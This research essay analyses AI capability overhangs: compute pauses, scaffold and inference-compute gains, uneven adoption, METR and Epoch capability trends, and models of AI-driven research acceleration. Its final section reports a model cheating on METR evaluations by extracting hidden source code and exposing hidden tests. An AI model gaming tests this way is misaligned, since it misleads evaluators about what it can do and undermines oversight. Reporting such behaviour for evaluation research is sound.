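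AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* first proposes a temporary pause, which the government could enforce by making companies use all their compute to serve customers. The group warns that companies might generate training data in advance and that engineers would go on making models cheaper to run. The data and the efficiency gains would both be ready for use when the pause ended. The group also recognises that unused compute could make progress very fast after an international agreement collapsed, but considers this less important for American rules, which it expects to gain a year or so at most.

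Plan A would put the supply of new chips under joint US and Chinese control, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. It would also ration compute through a cap-and-trade scheme, as Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project explains in an interview (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026). But these controls would not prevent the build-up that worries Forethought. Plan S, a proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would restrict large training runs and dangerous AI research, and track chips to verify compliance. Because it covers algorithms as well as training, it would remove one of the main sources of a jump.

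Amodei does want to restrict chips for China, and he supports three bills on the subject, which Mowshowitz (2026) discusses in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the United States has room to slow down because it has about nine times as much AI compute as China. An American government that accepted this reasoning would want to keep a large stock of chips during a slowdown, but the same stock would speed up development afterwards, so the aim of keeping a lead over China conflicts with the aim of avoiding a jump.

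Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, draws a different conclusion from the idea of an overhang. Thompson, who writes about technology and business strategy, argues that models have improved so quickly that overhangs have already formed, including one in capabilities that people have not yet put to use, and that slower progress would reduce them. Thompson believes the companies' concern for safety is sincere, but points out that a slowdown would also help their business. Rao (2026), in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, subtitled "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI", also presents slower development as a route to faster progress.

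Thompson's argument and the warning about stored-up chips can both be true. If developers released no better models for a year, businesses would have time to find more uses for existing ones, while chip factories kept adding to the hardware available for the next generation of models.

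## Unused abilities of existing models

Unused ability can build up as well as unused chips. The term capability overhang covers two different kinds:

- Undiscovered ability is what a model could do if somebody found the right way to run it.
- Unadopted ability is what some people already do with a model while most others don't.

Among unused abilities, only undiscovered ones can cause a jump in what AI can do. If someone finds a better way to run a model, the best performance anyone can get from it rises at once, without a new training run. When more people adopt abilities that were already known, the best performance stays the same, but the effects on work and the economy can grow quickly.

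### Getting more from a finished model

Researchers call the work of drawing out a model's abilities elicitation. Some methods need a little extra training, but none needs new pretraining:

- A prompt can include a few solved examples, which show the model what kind of answer the user wants.
- Step-by-step reasoning gives the model more calculation. A model does a roughly fixed amount for each token, so writing out intermediate results lets it spend more on a hard problem and build on those results.
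- Tools replace a weak ability with a reliable one. A model that makes mistakes in long division can send the numbers to a calculator.
- Agent software, also called a scaffold, runs the model in a loop. The model chooses an action, such as running a program, and the scaffold carries it out and returns the result. It may also store notes or have a second copy of the model check the work.
- A longer run gives the model time to notice mistakes and try another approach.

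Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, compared such techniques by their compute-equivalent gain. This is the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to get the same improvement without the technique:

compute-equivalent gain = C′ ÷ C.

Here C is the compute used to train the model, and C′ is the compute needed to train a model that scores as well without the technique.

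Suppose a model trained with 10²⁵ operations scores 60% on a test, and a new scaffold raises its score to 70%. If a model without the scaffold would need 10²⁶ operations to reach 70%, the scaffold has the same effect as ten times more training compute. Training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year, so the scaffold is equivalent to about 1.4 years of that growth. If better algorithms also count, and effective compute grows tenfold a year, it is equivalent to one year. A plot of the best score over time would show that year of progress on the day the scaffold came out. At that tenfold rate, the scaffold would have to match a ten-billion-fold increase in effective compute to reach AI Impacts' ten-year threshold for a substantial discontinuity.

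These were some of the estimates from 2023:

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Where | Cost of running, compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer (a calculator, a search engine and other tools) | over 20 | Facts, mathematics and dates | Same |
| A few solved examples in the prompt | over 26 | SuperGLUE, a set of language tests | 5 to 50 times |
| Step-by-step reasoning | over 9 | Many tests | 10 times |
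| LATS, an agent scaffold | over 10 | HumanEval, a programming test | About 80 times |
| A checker that picks the best of 100 answers | over 26 | A mathematics test | 200 times |

Most of the figures are lower bounds. For example, Toolformer, with 6.7 billion weights, beat the 175-billion-weight GPT-3, which had used about 20 times as much training compute, so Toolformer's gain was equivalent to increasing training compute more than about 20-fold. Any extra training typically cost less than 1% as much as the original run, so many more people could afford to improve a model than to build one.

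The gains were often limited to particular tasks. Training a model to follow instructions improved its scores on tests of following instructions as much as multiplying its training compute by more than 3,900, but it did not help on many other language tests. Davidson and colleagues took their data from other researchers' papers and had little confidence in any single estimate. They also could not say how far the gains would add up when developers combined techniques. Developers have since trained models to reason step by step and use tools, so current models already have much of what these techniques once added.

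### Better agent software

More recent measurements show that scaffolds can still make a large difference. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the software problems in SWE-bench Verified with a simple scaffold and 62.2% with the best public one. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), found that the advantage of the best scaffolds on SWE-bench peaked in late 2024, when they raised the average success rate by almost 40%. The gap then appeared to narrow, but AISI could not tell whether scaffolds had become less important or the test had become too easy to show the difference.

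On other tests the gap remained large. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models, each with three scaffolds, on questions that required web searches, files and several steps of reasoning. On the harder questions, the choice of scaffold changed the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.7 by 28 percentage points, more than for the two weaker Claude models, although Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold. For GPT-5.5 the difference was only 6 points. The 28-point figure excludes attempts spoiled by a software fault, and counting those as failures halves it. The simplest scaffold also had slightly different tools from the other two, which may explain part of the difference.

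A better scaffold can make a model cheaper to use as well as more accurate. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues compared scaffolds built for particular tests with one general-purpose scaffold across 18 models. In the strongest cases, the specialised scaffold reached the same accuracy at about a hundredth of the cost. They estimate that the price of a given level of performance falls about tenfold a year, so a hundredfold saving equals about two years of progress. A saving that large across most work would create a new hardware overhang. But these scaffolds may work well only on the tests they were built for, and some made certain models perform worse.

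In a different kind of test, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found almost no gain from replacing its own simple scaffolds with the developers' coding agents, Claude Code and Codex. It measured how long a software task Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 could complete with each setup, and any improvement was not statistically significant. According to METR, this is because companies design these agents for people who check in on the work, whereas its test tasks run without anyone's help.

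Testing a model with several scaffolds reveals more of its ability than testing it with one. In *ReCreate* (2026), five human-designed scaffolds running the same model solved 184 software issues between them, but the best one solved only 147. The paper treats the other 37 as ability that a better scaffold could recover. That is probably an overestimate, since using five scaffolds also gives the model five chances to solve an issue by luck.

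### Longer running time

Evaluators usually limit the number of tokens a model can use on a task, to keep tests affordable. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, raised these limits for six models released between May 2025 and March 2026:

| Test | Usual limit (tokens) | Raised limit | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
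| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (work at a command line) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software problems) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The small gain on TerminalBench means little, because its limit rose by less than half. But on HealthBench, a limit more than 600 times as high made almost no difference. AISI suggests that extra running time helps most when a model can check its own work, for example by running a program.

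Some of these gains would be hard to get in practice. A model could submit many answers, and a run counted as a success if any was right. In half the runs, the software also told the model whether each answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points with this feedback and 8.3 without it. The FrontierMath result is based on only 12 problems.

The effect was much larger in cybersecurity. Researchers summarise such results with a time horizon, which is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes at a given success rate. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million lengthened the best models' time horizon at 80% success from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. AISI had estimated that the horizon doubled every 4.7 months at the lower limit, so this sevenfold increase, or 2.8 doublings, was equivalent to about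 13 months of progress.

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from March 2026, reports that a run with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average. Abilities that standard tests miss can therefore be within an ordinary user's budget.

Newer models gained more from long runs than older ones, so testing with a fixed token limit leaves more ability unmeasured with each generation. For models released over the previous year, AISI found that the trend in cyber time horizons was about 60% steeper at the higher limit. This pattern may not hold for all software work. When METR gave Opus 4.5 with Claude Code four times as many tokens, the model's measured time horizon barely changed.

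### How evaluators miss abilities

The clearest case of an underestimated model comes from CORE-Bench, which tests whether an AI agent can reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code and data. In late 2025 the test's developers reported that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42%. Within days Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher, told them that the model did far better with a different scaffold, Claude Code. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* reports that this change raised the score to 78%. Correcting the grading and removing an impossible task raised it to 95%. Results from the older Opus 4.1 would not have led anyone to expect the gain from Claude Code, since that model scored almost 10 points lower with it than with the original scaffold.

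Published scores jumped from 42% to 95% in about a week, though the model had not changed. People who already ran it with Claude Code had the benefit from the start, so the jump mostly reflected what evaluators had learned about the model.

Such cases do not show how often evaluators underestimate models at release, and poor reporting makes underestimates hard to spot. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) audited thousands of academic papers that tested language models. Only 21% of the full papers on reasoning models disclosed whether the researchers had turned reasoning on. The median paper also tested a model well behind the best available one, and this gap was growing. Someone who learns about AI from these papers will find current systems surprisingly good, even if progress has been steady.

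Missed abilities matter most when a developer decides whether a model is safe to release. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that a technique discovered later could show that the model's safeguards were too weak. Davidson and colleagues suggest a safety buffer, with protective measures starting below the level of ability considered dangerous. If a developer expects later techniques to improve a model as much as a tenfold increase in training compute would, the buffer should cover at least that much improvement.

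### Abilities that few people use

OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) defines "capability overhang" as the gap between what AI tools can do and how typical users use them. The company measured this gap by counting reasoning tokens, the text that a model generates while working out an answer. Among subscribers to the same paid plan, a user at the 95th percentile used seven times as many as the median user. OpenAI's own employees used 15 times as many as the median subscriber. Even among active users at companies that pay for ChatGPT, 19% had never tried its data analysis and 14% had never used reasoning.

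These figures show that people use AI very unevenly, but they don't measure how much value people are missing. A subscriber who asks simple questions may have no use for seven times as much reasoning. The heise online article *OpenAI is concerned about the gap between AI capabilities and applications* objects that OpenAI treats heavier use as higher productivity, and points out that the company would benefit most from heavier use.

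Ethan Mollick, who writes about using AI at work, argues from experience in *The Overhang* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 are already good enough to transform large parts of the economy. He says they can reliably do weeks of human work with proper guidance. For example, Fable 5.1 reconstructed the novelist Umberto Eco's library in 3D from videos, photographs and catalogues. It placed about 5,000 identified books on the shelves and marked how certain it was of each. Even an expert user can be unaware of what a model can already do. Mollick learned that GPT-6 Astra could operate Blender, a complicated 3D modelling program, only when it did so without instructions.

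Differences between users can be large even within one workplace. METR (2026) analysed 5,305 sessions in which seven of its technical staff used Claude Code. A language model estimated how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. By this measure, the speedup on those tasks ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times across the seven staff. The estimates are rough, and people may give an agent tasks they would otherwise have skipped, so the gain in useful output was probably smaller.

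### Whether slow adoption reflects missing reliability

A business may have good reason not to use a model that often fails. METR put GPT-5's time horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes for a 50% success rate, but only 25 minutes for 80%, according to figures posted on the forum LessWrong (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). Even work that passes a test may not be good enough to use. In March 2026 METR reported that software maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written changes that had passed SWE-bench Verified's automatic tests.

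Suppose a job takes a person two hours. If a model tries it first, and the person checks the result and redoes the job whenever the model has failed, the average time is

checking time + (chance of failure × 2 hours).

| Model's success rate | Checking takes 15 minutes | Checking takes 1 hour |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 hour 15 minutes | 2 hours |
| 80% | 39 minutes | 1 hour 24 minutes |
| 99% | 16 minutes | 1 hour 1 minute |

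With a 50% success rate and an hour of checking, the model saves no time, so no useful ability is going unused. Someone who can check the same work in 15 minutes saves more than a third of the time. This could explain why experts like Mollick get so much from current models, because they can often spot errors quickly. It also means training people to use AI would achieve less than OpenAI hopes in jobs where checking is slow.

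How reliable a model must be for a job depends on how long its work takes to check and how much harm a missed mistake does. Total use would therefore probably rise smoothly as models improve, unless many jobs require similar reliability or models become reliable enough that people stop checking.

Judgment may remain a bottleneck for longer than coding. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Research ideas are also slow to check, because a poor one can take months to fail.

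Narayanan and co-author Sayash Kapoor expect AI's effects to be gradual, with the largest economic effects taking decades, even if methods improve quickly. They argue that each stage between a new method and its widespread use has its own speed limit. Models have become much more capable since their essay was published in April 2025, but hospitals still need to reorganise and retrain staff to use them. Mollick can therefore be right about what current models can do even if no sudden economic change follows.

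AI companies are an important exception, because using their own models can help them develop better ones faster. Newsroom America also describes a METR study from November 2026 which suggested that AI might have doubled the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. If such a company started using abilities its models already had, AI could therefore improve faster, although the company's staff are probably already among the heaviest users.

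## What AI capability curves show up to late 2026

If AI progress comes in jumps, they should appear in repeated measurements of the best available models. METR's time horizon and Epoch AI's Capabilities Index are the two best-known measures covering many models over several years. Both began to rise faster around 2024, but neither has jumped by close to ten years of progress.

### How METR measures a time horizon

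To express a model's ability in human working time, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt a set of tasks, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as each task's length. An AI agent then attempts every task six times. METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results, which can be written as

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/H)^β),

where t is the length of the task, H is the time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls off on longer tasks. At t = H the chance is 50%. GPT-5's horizons of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80% imply a β of about 0.8. The same curve gives it roughly a 27% chance on an eight-hour task.

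That average combines very different results on individual tasks. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, and agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. It doesn't mean that a model can do any job that takes a person two hours, because the test tasks are self-contained, a program can check the answers, and the human times come from people new to the project.

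*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that METR's time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours, compared with about one hour in March 2025. METR had to add harder tasks to measure this, because its previous collection gave unreliable readings above 16 hours. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in that collection would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those 31 and relied on estimates for the rest.

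Going from one hour to 27 hours takes 4.75 doublings. Over 20 months, that is one doubling every 4.2 months, a little slower than the reported 3.6 months. The two figures are compatible because a fitted line doesn't have to pass through the first and last data points, and the tasks changed in between.

### Whether the horizon bent or jumped

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives doubling times for three periods, measured with an older set of 170 tasks and with the revised set of 228:

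| Models released from | Older tasks | Revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days (older measurements for the earliest models) |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Doubling times are shorter when measured from later starting dates, so the curve bent upwards. The November figure of 3.6 months is about 110 days, which is no faster than the January estimates for models released from 2024. The simplest reading is that growth sped up once, around 2024, and then stayed roughly exponential. Being more precise is hard because changing the tasks alone moved the post-2023 doubling time from 165 days to 131. The revision cut the estimate for one version of GPT-4 by 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%.

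Part of the bend may come from the unit of measurement. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were all about equally hard for AI. A slight improvement can therefore move a model quickly through that whole range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. On the revised tasks, GPT-4 started at about 4 minutes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached an hour in early 2025, so the models released in between crossed this range. The effect cannot explain the later growth from 1 hour to 27 hours, because all of it was above 30 minutes.

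Errors in the human completion times affect the horizons more than the trend. If every task takes twice as long as METR thinks, all the horizons double but the slope stays the same. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, varied the treatment of these times and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a plausible systematic error could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR may also have given its harder tasks to more skilled people, which would make long tasks look too short and the slope wrong too. This possibility has not been tested.

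The best candidate for a jump in this series is Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, two and a half months after Opus 4.5. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that the horizon rose from about 5 hours to about 12, or 1.26 doublings. At one doubling every 131 days, that increase would have taken 5.4 months, about three months longer than it did. But METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. At the low end, the model would have been two months behind the trend, and at the high end more than 13 months ahead.

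In January 2026 Cotra, who later joined METR, forecast a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 60% chance that it would fall between 15 and 40 hours. By March she thought this was far too conservative. But the November measurement was 27 hours, close to her original forecast even allowing for the change of tasks. A single large measurement near the limit of a test is weak evidence that the trend has changed.

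Progress in 2025 was also undramatic. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) described having seen reasonable arguments that heavy investment in reinforcement learning might raise the horizon to eight hours by August 2025. GPT-5 came out that month with a horizon of just over two hours. Greenblatt concluded that progress was somewhat faster than before, but that the larger training runs had not produced a very large jump.

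### Epoch AI's Capabilities Index

A single test is useful only while models score somewhere between chance and the maximum. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* gets round this by combining many tests into one scale. The underlying model gives each AI system an ability C and each test a difficulty D, and predicts the score as

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D))),

where a measures how sharply the test separates weak models from strong ones. Fitting all these numbers together makes it possible to compare two models that never took the same test. An old model may have taken only easy tests and a new one only hard ones, but models from the years between took both and so connect the two ends of the scale. By convention, Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150.

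The index's points have no natural unit like hours. Because the method treats ability as a single quantity, an enormous improvement at one kind of task may barely raise a model's score. The index therefore shows the general pace of progress well but is poor at detecting a narrow jump.

In December 2025 Epoch AI fitted two straight lines to the best scores on the index and found a break around April 2024. The index rose by about 8 points a year before the break and about 15 after it. In a later comparison, Epoch AI found that METR's time horizons and an index of mathematical tests had also sped up. It linked this to reasoning models, which developers train with reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. A fourth measure, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration, but it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. It also tested models without outside tools,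 which recent training has not focused on.

The measures that show progress speeding up rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. Progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check. Newsroom America reports that in METR's November tests, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

At 15 points a year, a model that lands 5 points above the trend line is four months ahead. Deviations of this size make it hard to tell a one-time jump from faster growth. If the index jumps by 8 points and then continues at 15 points a year, it gains 15.5 points in six months. If it instead speeds up to 30 points a year with no jump, it gains 15. The two cases differ clearly only later, with gains of 23 and 30 points after a year.

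Observers have read the 2026 data both as a single jump and as a faster pace. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looks only at public models can argue that there was one step, at Anthropic's Claude Mythos, and no other change in pace. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI that builds better AI.) Mowshowitz thinks this reading is untenable once Anthropic's unreleased models are included, which puts the pace at about 1.9 times the earlier one. The latest evidence therefore favours a second bend in the curve over a single jump, but most of the deciding data points come from Anthropic.

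### Claude Mythos and software flaws

Narrow abilities can still move further than the general index. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it described a leap in the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws, and gave access only to selected organisations. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) checked the claim against the public evidence. It combined about fifteen tests into a cybersecurity version of Epoch's index. Most of them tested exploitation, which means writing code that takes advantage of a known flaw.

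Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). AISI's time horizon for cyber tasks had been doubling every 4.7 months, and at that rate, seven months of progress lengthens it by a factor of 2.8. Security teams would certainly notice such a gain, but AI Impacts' threshold for a discontinuity is ten years of progress, which is 17 times as long.

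Some individual results looked much more abrupt. On Cooling Tower, a simulated network that an AI has to attack from start to finish, Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and every other model failed all 10. Mythos Preview could also often exploit a flaw to run any code on the target machine, which earlier models could rarely do. As with the 1,000-step task earlier, moderate gains per step could explain these all-or-nothing results.

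GPT-5.5 initially seemed to equal Mythos Preview on several tests, partly because both scored near the maximum. Some comparisons also used an earlier version of Mythos, from partway through its development, that was close to GPT-5.5. Newer, harder tests showed that the April version was far ahead. The apparent size of the jump therefore depends on which version of Mythos and which tests are used.

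It is less clear that Mythos Preview was a leap at finding flaws. Across 21 organisations, recorded serious vulnerabilities were 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had also provided up to $100 million in credits for the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much funding. In curl, a heavily audited code library whose maintainers had already been using other AI scanners, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that the model's main advantages in finding flaws were that it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws were serious.

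The gain in exploitation may have come simply from a larger model. Mowshowitz argued in *Claude Mythos #3* that Mythos was roughly on trend given its size and the time since earlier models. On this view, the real break was that Anthropic could increase model size again. A pause in one input, followed by catch-up, would produce the same pattern.

### Open problems in mathematics

A proof of an open problem either works or it doesn't, so a model that gets nine-tenths of the way scores the same as one that cannot begin. AI had settled no major open problem before May 2026, but by November it had settled several. In May, as The Decoder reported, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. By July, Anthropic's Fable had helped find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in algebra. The mathematician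 Terence Tao thought it highly unlikely that brute force would find this counterexample. The refutation of the 3SUM hypothesis followed in October.

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. The hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, had been open since 1859. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean community certified it as correct the next day. A shorter version of 76,000 lines existed by 25 November, according to a note by the mathematician Michael Rubinstein.

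The years-of-progress measure does not work here because AI had never solved a problem of this kind. The past rate was zero, so any success would count as an infinite jump. Human progress does not give a usable trend either. The Clay Mathematics Institute listed the Riemann hypothesis among its seven prize problems in 2000, and mathematicians had solved only one of the others by 2025.

Graded measures of AI's mathematical ability had been rising for at least two years. Google DeepMind's systems scored 28 of 42 points at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, and 35 in 2025. When FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems with known answers, appeared in November 2024, the leading models solved less than 2% of it. By December 2025, OpenAI was reporting about 40% for GPT-5.2. Epoch AI's mathematical index had also begun to rise faster. These trends gave good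 reason to expect AI to start producing new mathematics.

They could not have predicted from the curves the date or which problems would be solved. METR can say how long its tasks take a person, but nobody knew how much more work a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would take. The number of attempts matters too. If each attempt has a 1 in 100,000 chance of success, 1,000 independent attempts have a 1% chance of producing a proof. If better models raise the chance per attempt to 1 in 1,000, the same number of attempts has a 63% chance. Progress could therefore be smooth on a logarithmic scale and still make a proof go from very unlikely to likely within a few model generations.

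People also affect when results arrive. Alpöge guided the approach until, in his words, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz). A different choice of problem or approach could have produced the result months earlier or later. So although the run of proofs is good evidence of how capable the models had become by late 2026, it is weak evidence that their mathematical ability jumped that year.

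### When AI does the research

People have largely driven the progress that these curves describe. If AI systems take over AI research, each improvement helps produce the next. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *Hard Takeoff* (2008) that such a loop should either die out or accelerate explosively, since steady growth would require exactly the right returns to research.

A simple model makes the claim precise. Let A be software efficiency, meaning how much AI work a fixed stock of chips can do, and let R be all the research done so far. Suppose that

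A ∝ R^r.

The exponent r is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research doubles once. For A to double, R has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, the research also goes twice as fast after each doubling. Every doubling therefore takes

2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

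times as long as the last. The table assumes that the first one takes six months.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for 3 doublings | Time for 10 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 22 months | 148 months |
| 1 | 1 | 18 months | 60 months |
| 1.25 | 0.87 | 16 months | 35 months |
| 2 | 0.71 | 13 months | 20 months |

Yudkowsky is right about this equation in the long run. When r is above 1, the doublings get shorter so quickly that infinitely many of them fit in a finite time. With r = 1.25, the model reaches infinity after 46 months, so in practice it stops applying before then, as software approaches the best that the hardware allows. When r is below 1, growth keeps slowing.

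But neither outcome has to be abrupt. With r = 0.8, efficiency still grows roughly as the fourth power of time. The first three doublings take 22 months in that case and 16 months with r = 1.25, a difference that would be difficult to see in noisy data. Growth can therefore look fairly steady for years if r is close to 1, even if it isn't exactly 1.

Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought, in *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), used a range for r from 0.4 to 3.6, with a middle value of 1.2. At the low end each doubling takes 2.8 times as long as the last, and at the high end 0.6 times as long, so the evidence leaves open whether doublings would slow down or speed up. Allowing for this uncertainty and for limits to software progress, they gave about a 60% chance that automated research would compress more than three years of AI progress into one, and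 about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. Only compressing more than ten years into one would come near AI Impacts' threshold for a substantial discontinuity.

### Whether computing power holds research back

AI researchers need chips to test their ideas, and a software improvement doesn't add any chips. How much this matters depends on whether more thinking can replace experiments. Suppose labour and computing power are equally important to research, and the computing power stays fixed. Economists would describe the easy case with a formula in which research output is proportional to

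√(labour × compute).

In the hard case, the two inputs complement each other, and output is proportional to their harmonic mean:

| Increase in research labour | Output, easy case | Output, hard case |
|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 3.2-fold | 1.8-fold |
| 100-fold | 10-fold | 1.98-fold |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 2-fold |

In the hard case, a software-only explosion is impossible, because any number of AI researchers could at most double the pace and further growth would require more chips. Even in the easy case, an explosion requires a higher r. A doubling of efficiency now speeds up research by a factor of √2 instead of 2, so each doubling takes 2^(1/r − ½) times as long as the last. This factor is 1.23 at r = 1.25, and the doublings get shorter only if r is above 2.

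This correction may be too large or too small, depending on where an estimate of r comes from. In past research, the number of people and the amount of computing power grew together, which makes it hard to separate their effects. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to do so in 2025 with data on four leading AI companies from 2014 to 2024. One version of their model implied that labour could readily replace compute, but a second version, which allowed for the increasing compute needed to run experiments at the scale of the largest AI models, implied that it could not. They could not tell from the data which version was right.

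### Signs of feedback in 2026

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most direct look at these questions from inside a company. It found that Anthropic's capabilities, measured on the company's own version of the Capabilities Index, had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, with an uncertainty range of about 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the acceleration. Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further.

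Cotra (2026) points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a doubling of the overall pace of progress implies a much larger speedup of the researchers themselves. Progress comes from both software and growing training compute. If each normally contributes half and only software speeds up, software has to advance three times as fast to double the total. Under the square-root formula above, tripling research output with the same compute takes nine times as much labour. Cotra allows for AI causing only some of the acceleration and gets a range of 4 to 9 times. Because easy ideas run out sooner at the faster pace, the current figure would have to be higher, perhaps 10. Anthropic's staff informally estimate it at about 12.

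This agreement is less reassuring than it seems, because people are poor judges of how much a tool speeds them up, and Cotra's figure depends on the assumed formula. In the table's hard case, no amount of labour could triple research output, so either the acceleration is partly due to other causes or labour replaces compute more easily than in that case.

A faster pace also doesn't show that r is above 1. While AI is taking over work from people, increasing automation raises the amount of research done, which can double the pace even when r is 0.8. The loop in the equation takes full effect only after AI has taken over most of the work. To estimate r, outsiders would need to see research effort and software efficiency over several doublings. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks, saying it could help competitors.

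Evidence from other companies looks less dramatic. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-style horizons with figures OpenAI and Google have published about their internal work. Extrapolating the benchmarks to 1 September 2026 gave a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success. That was 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for real work and 177 times Google's, which implies real horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. From June to October, OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly than the extrapolated one.

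Everyday research tasks are messier than METR's, and some may be impossible for anyone, which would keep the 80% horizon low however good the models became. Four months is also a short period for judging growth. Still, Naam's comparison gives strong reason to doubt that a model with a 27-hour horizon can do 27 hours of a researcher's job. The comparison conflicts less with METR's finding about Anthropic than it appears to, because an assistant that fails often can still speed up a researcher who can quickly check its work.

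### Unreleased models and other gaps

Public capability curves plot models by release date, which can be months after companies build them. If ability doubles every 3.6 months and a company releases a model every three months, each release improves on the last by a factor of 1.8. If the company holds one model back, the next release improves on the last public one by a factor of 3.2, even though internal progress was steady. The OpenAI model that disproved Erdős's conjecture was internal at the time, so the result could not have appeared on any chart of public models.

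METR doesn't measure every public model. Its May 2026 update listed GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 among recent models without a measured time horizon. An evaluation takes at least one to two weeks, partly because people have to check runs for cheating. Skipping a model makes the next measured one look like a larger step, and can shift the apparent date of a bend in the curve.

Cheating by models has made their capabilities harder to measure. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same agent software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. In another, its trial submissions included code that exposed the hidden tests. The measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and counted such runs. Counting them as failures may understate what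 the model could do without cheating, while counting them as successes would credit it with solving tasks it had cheated on.
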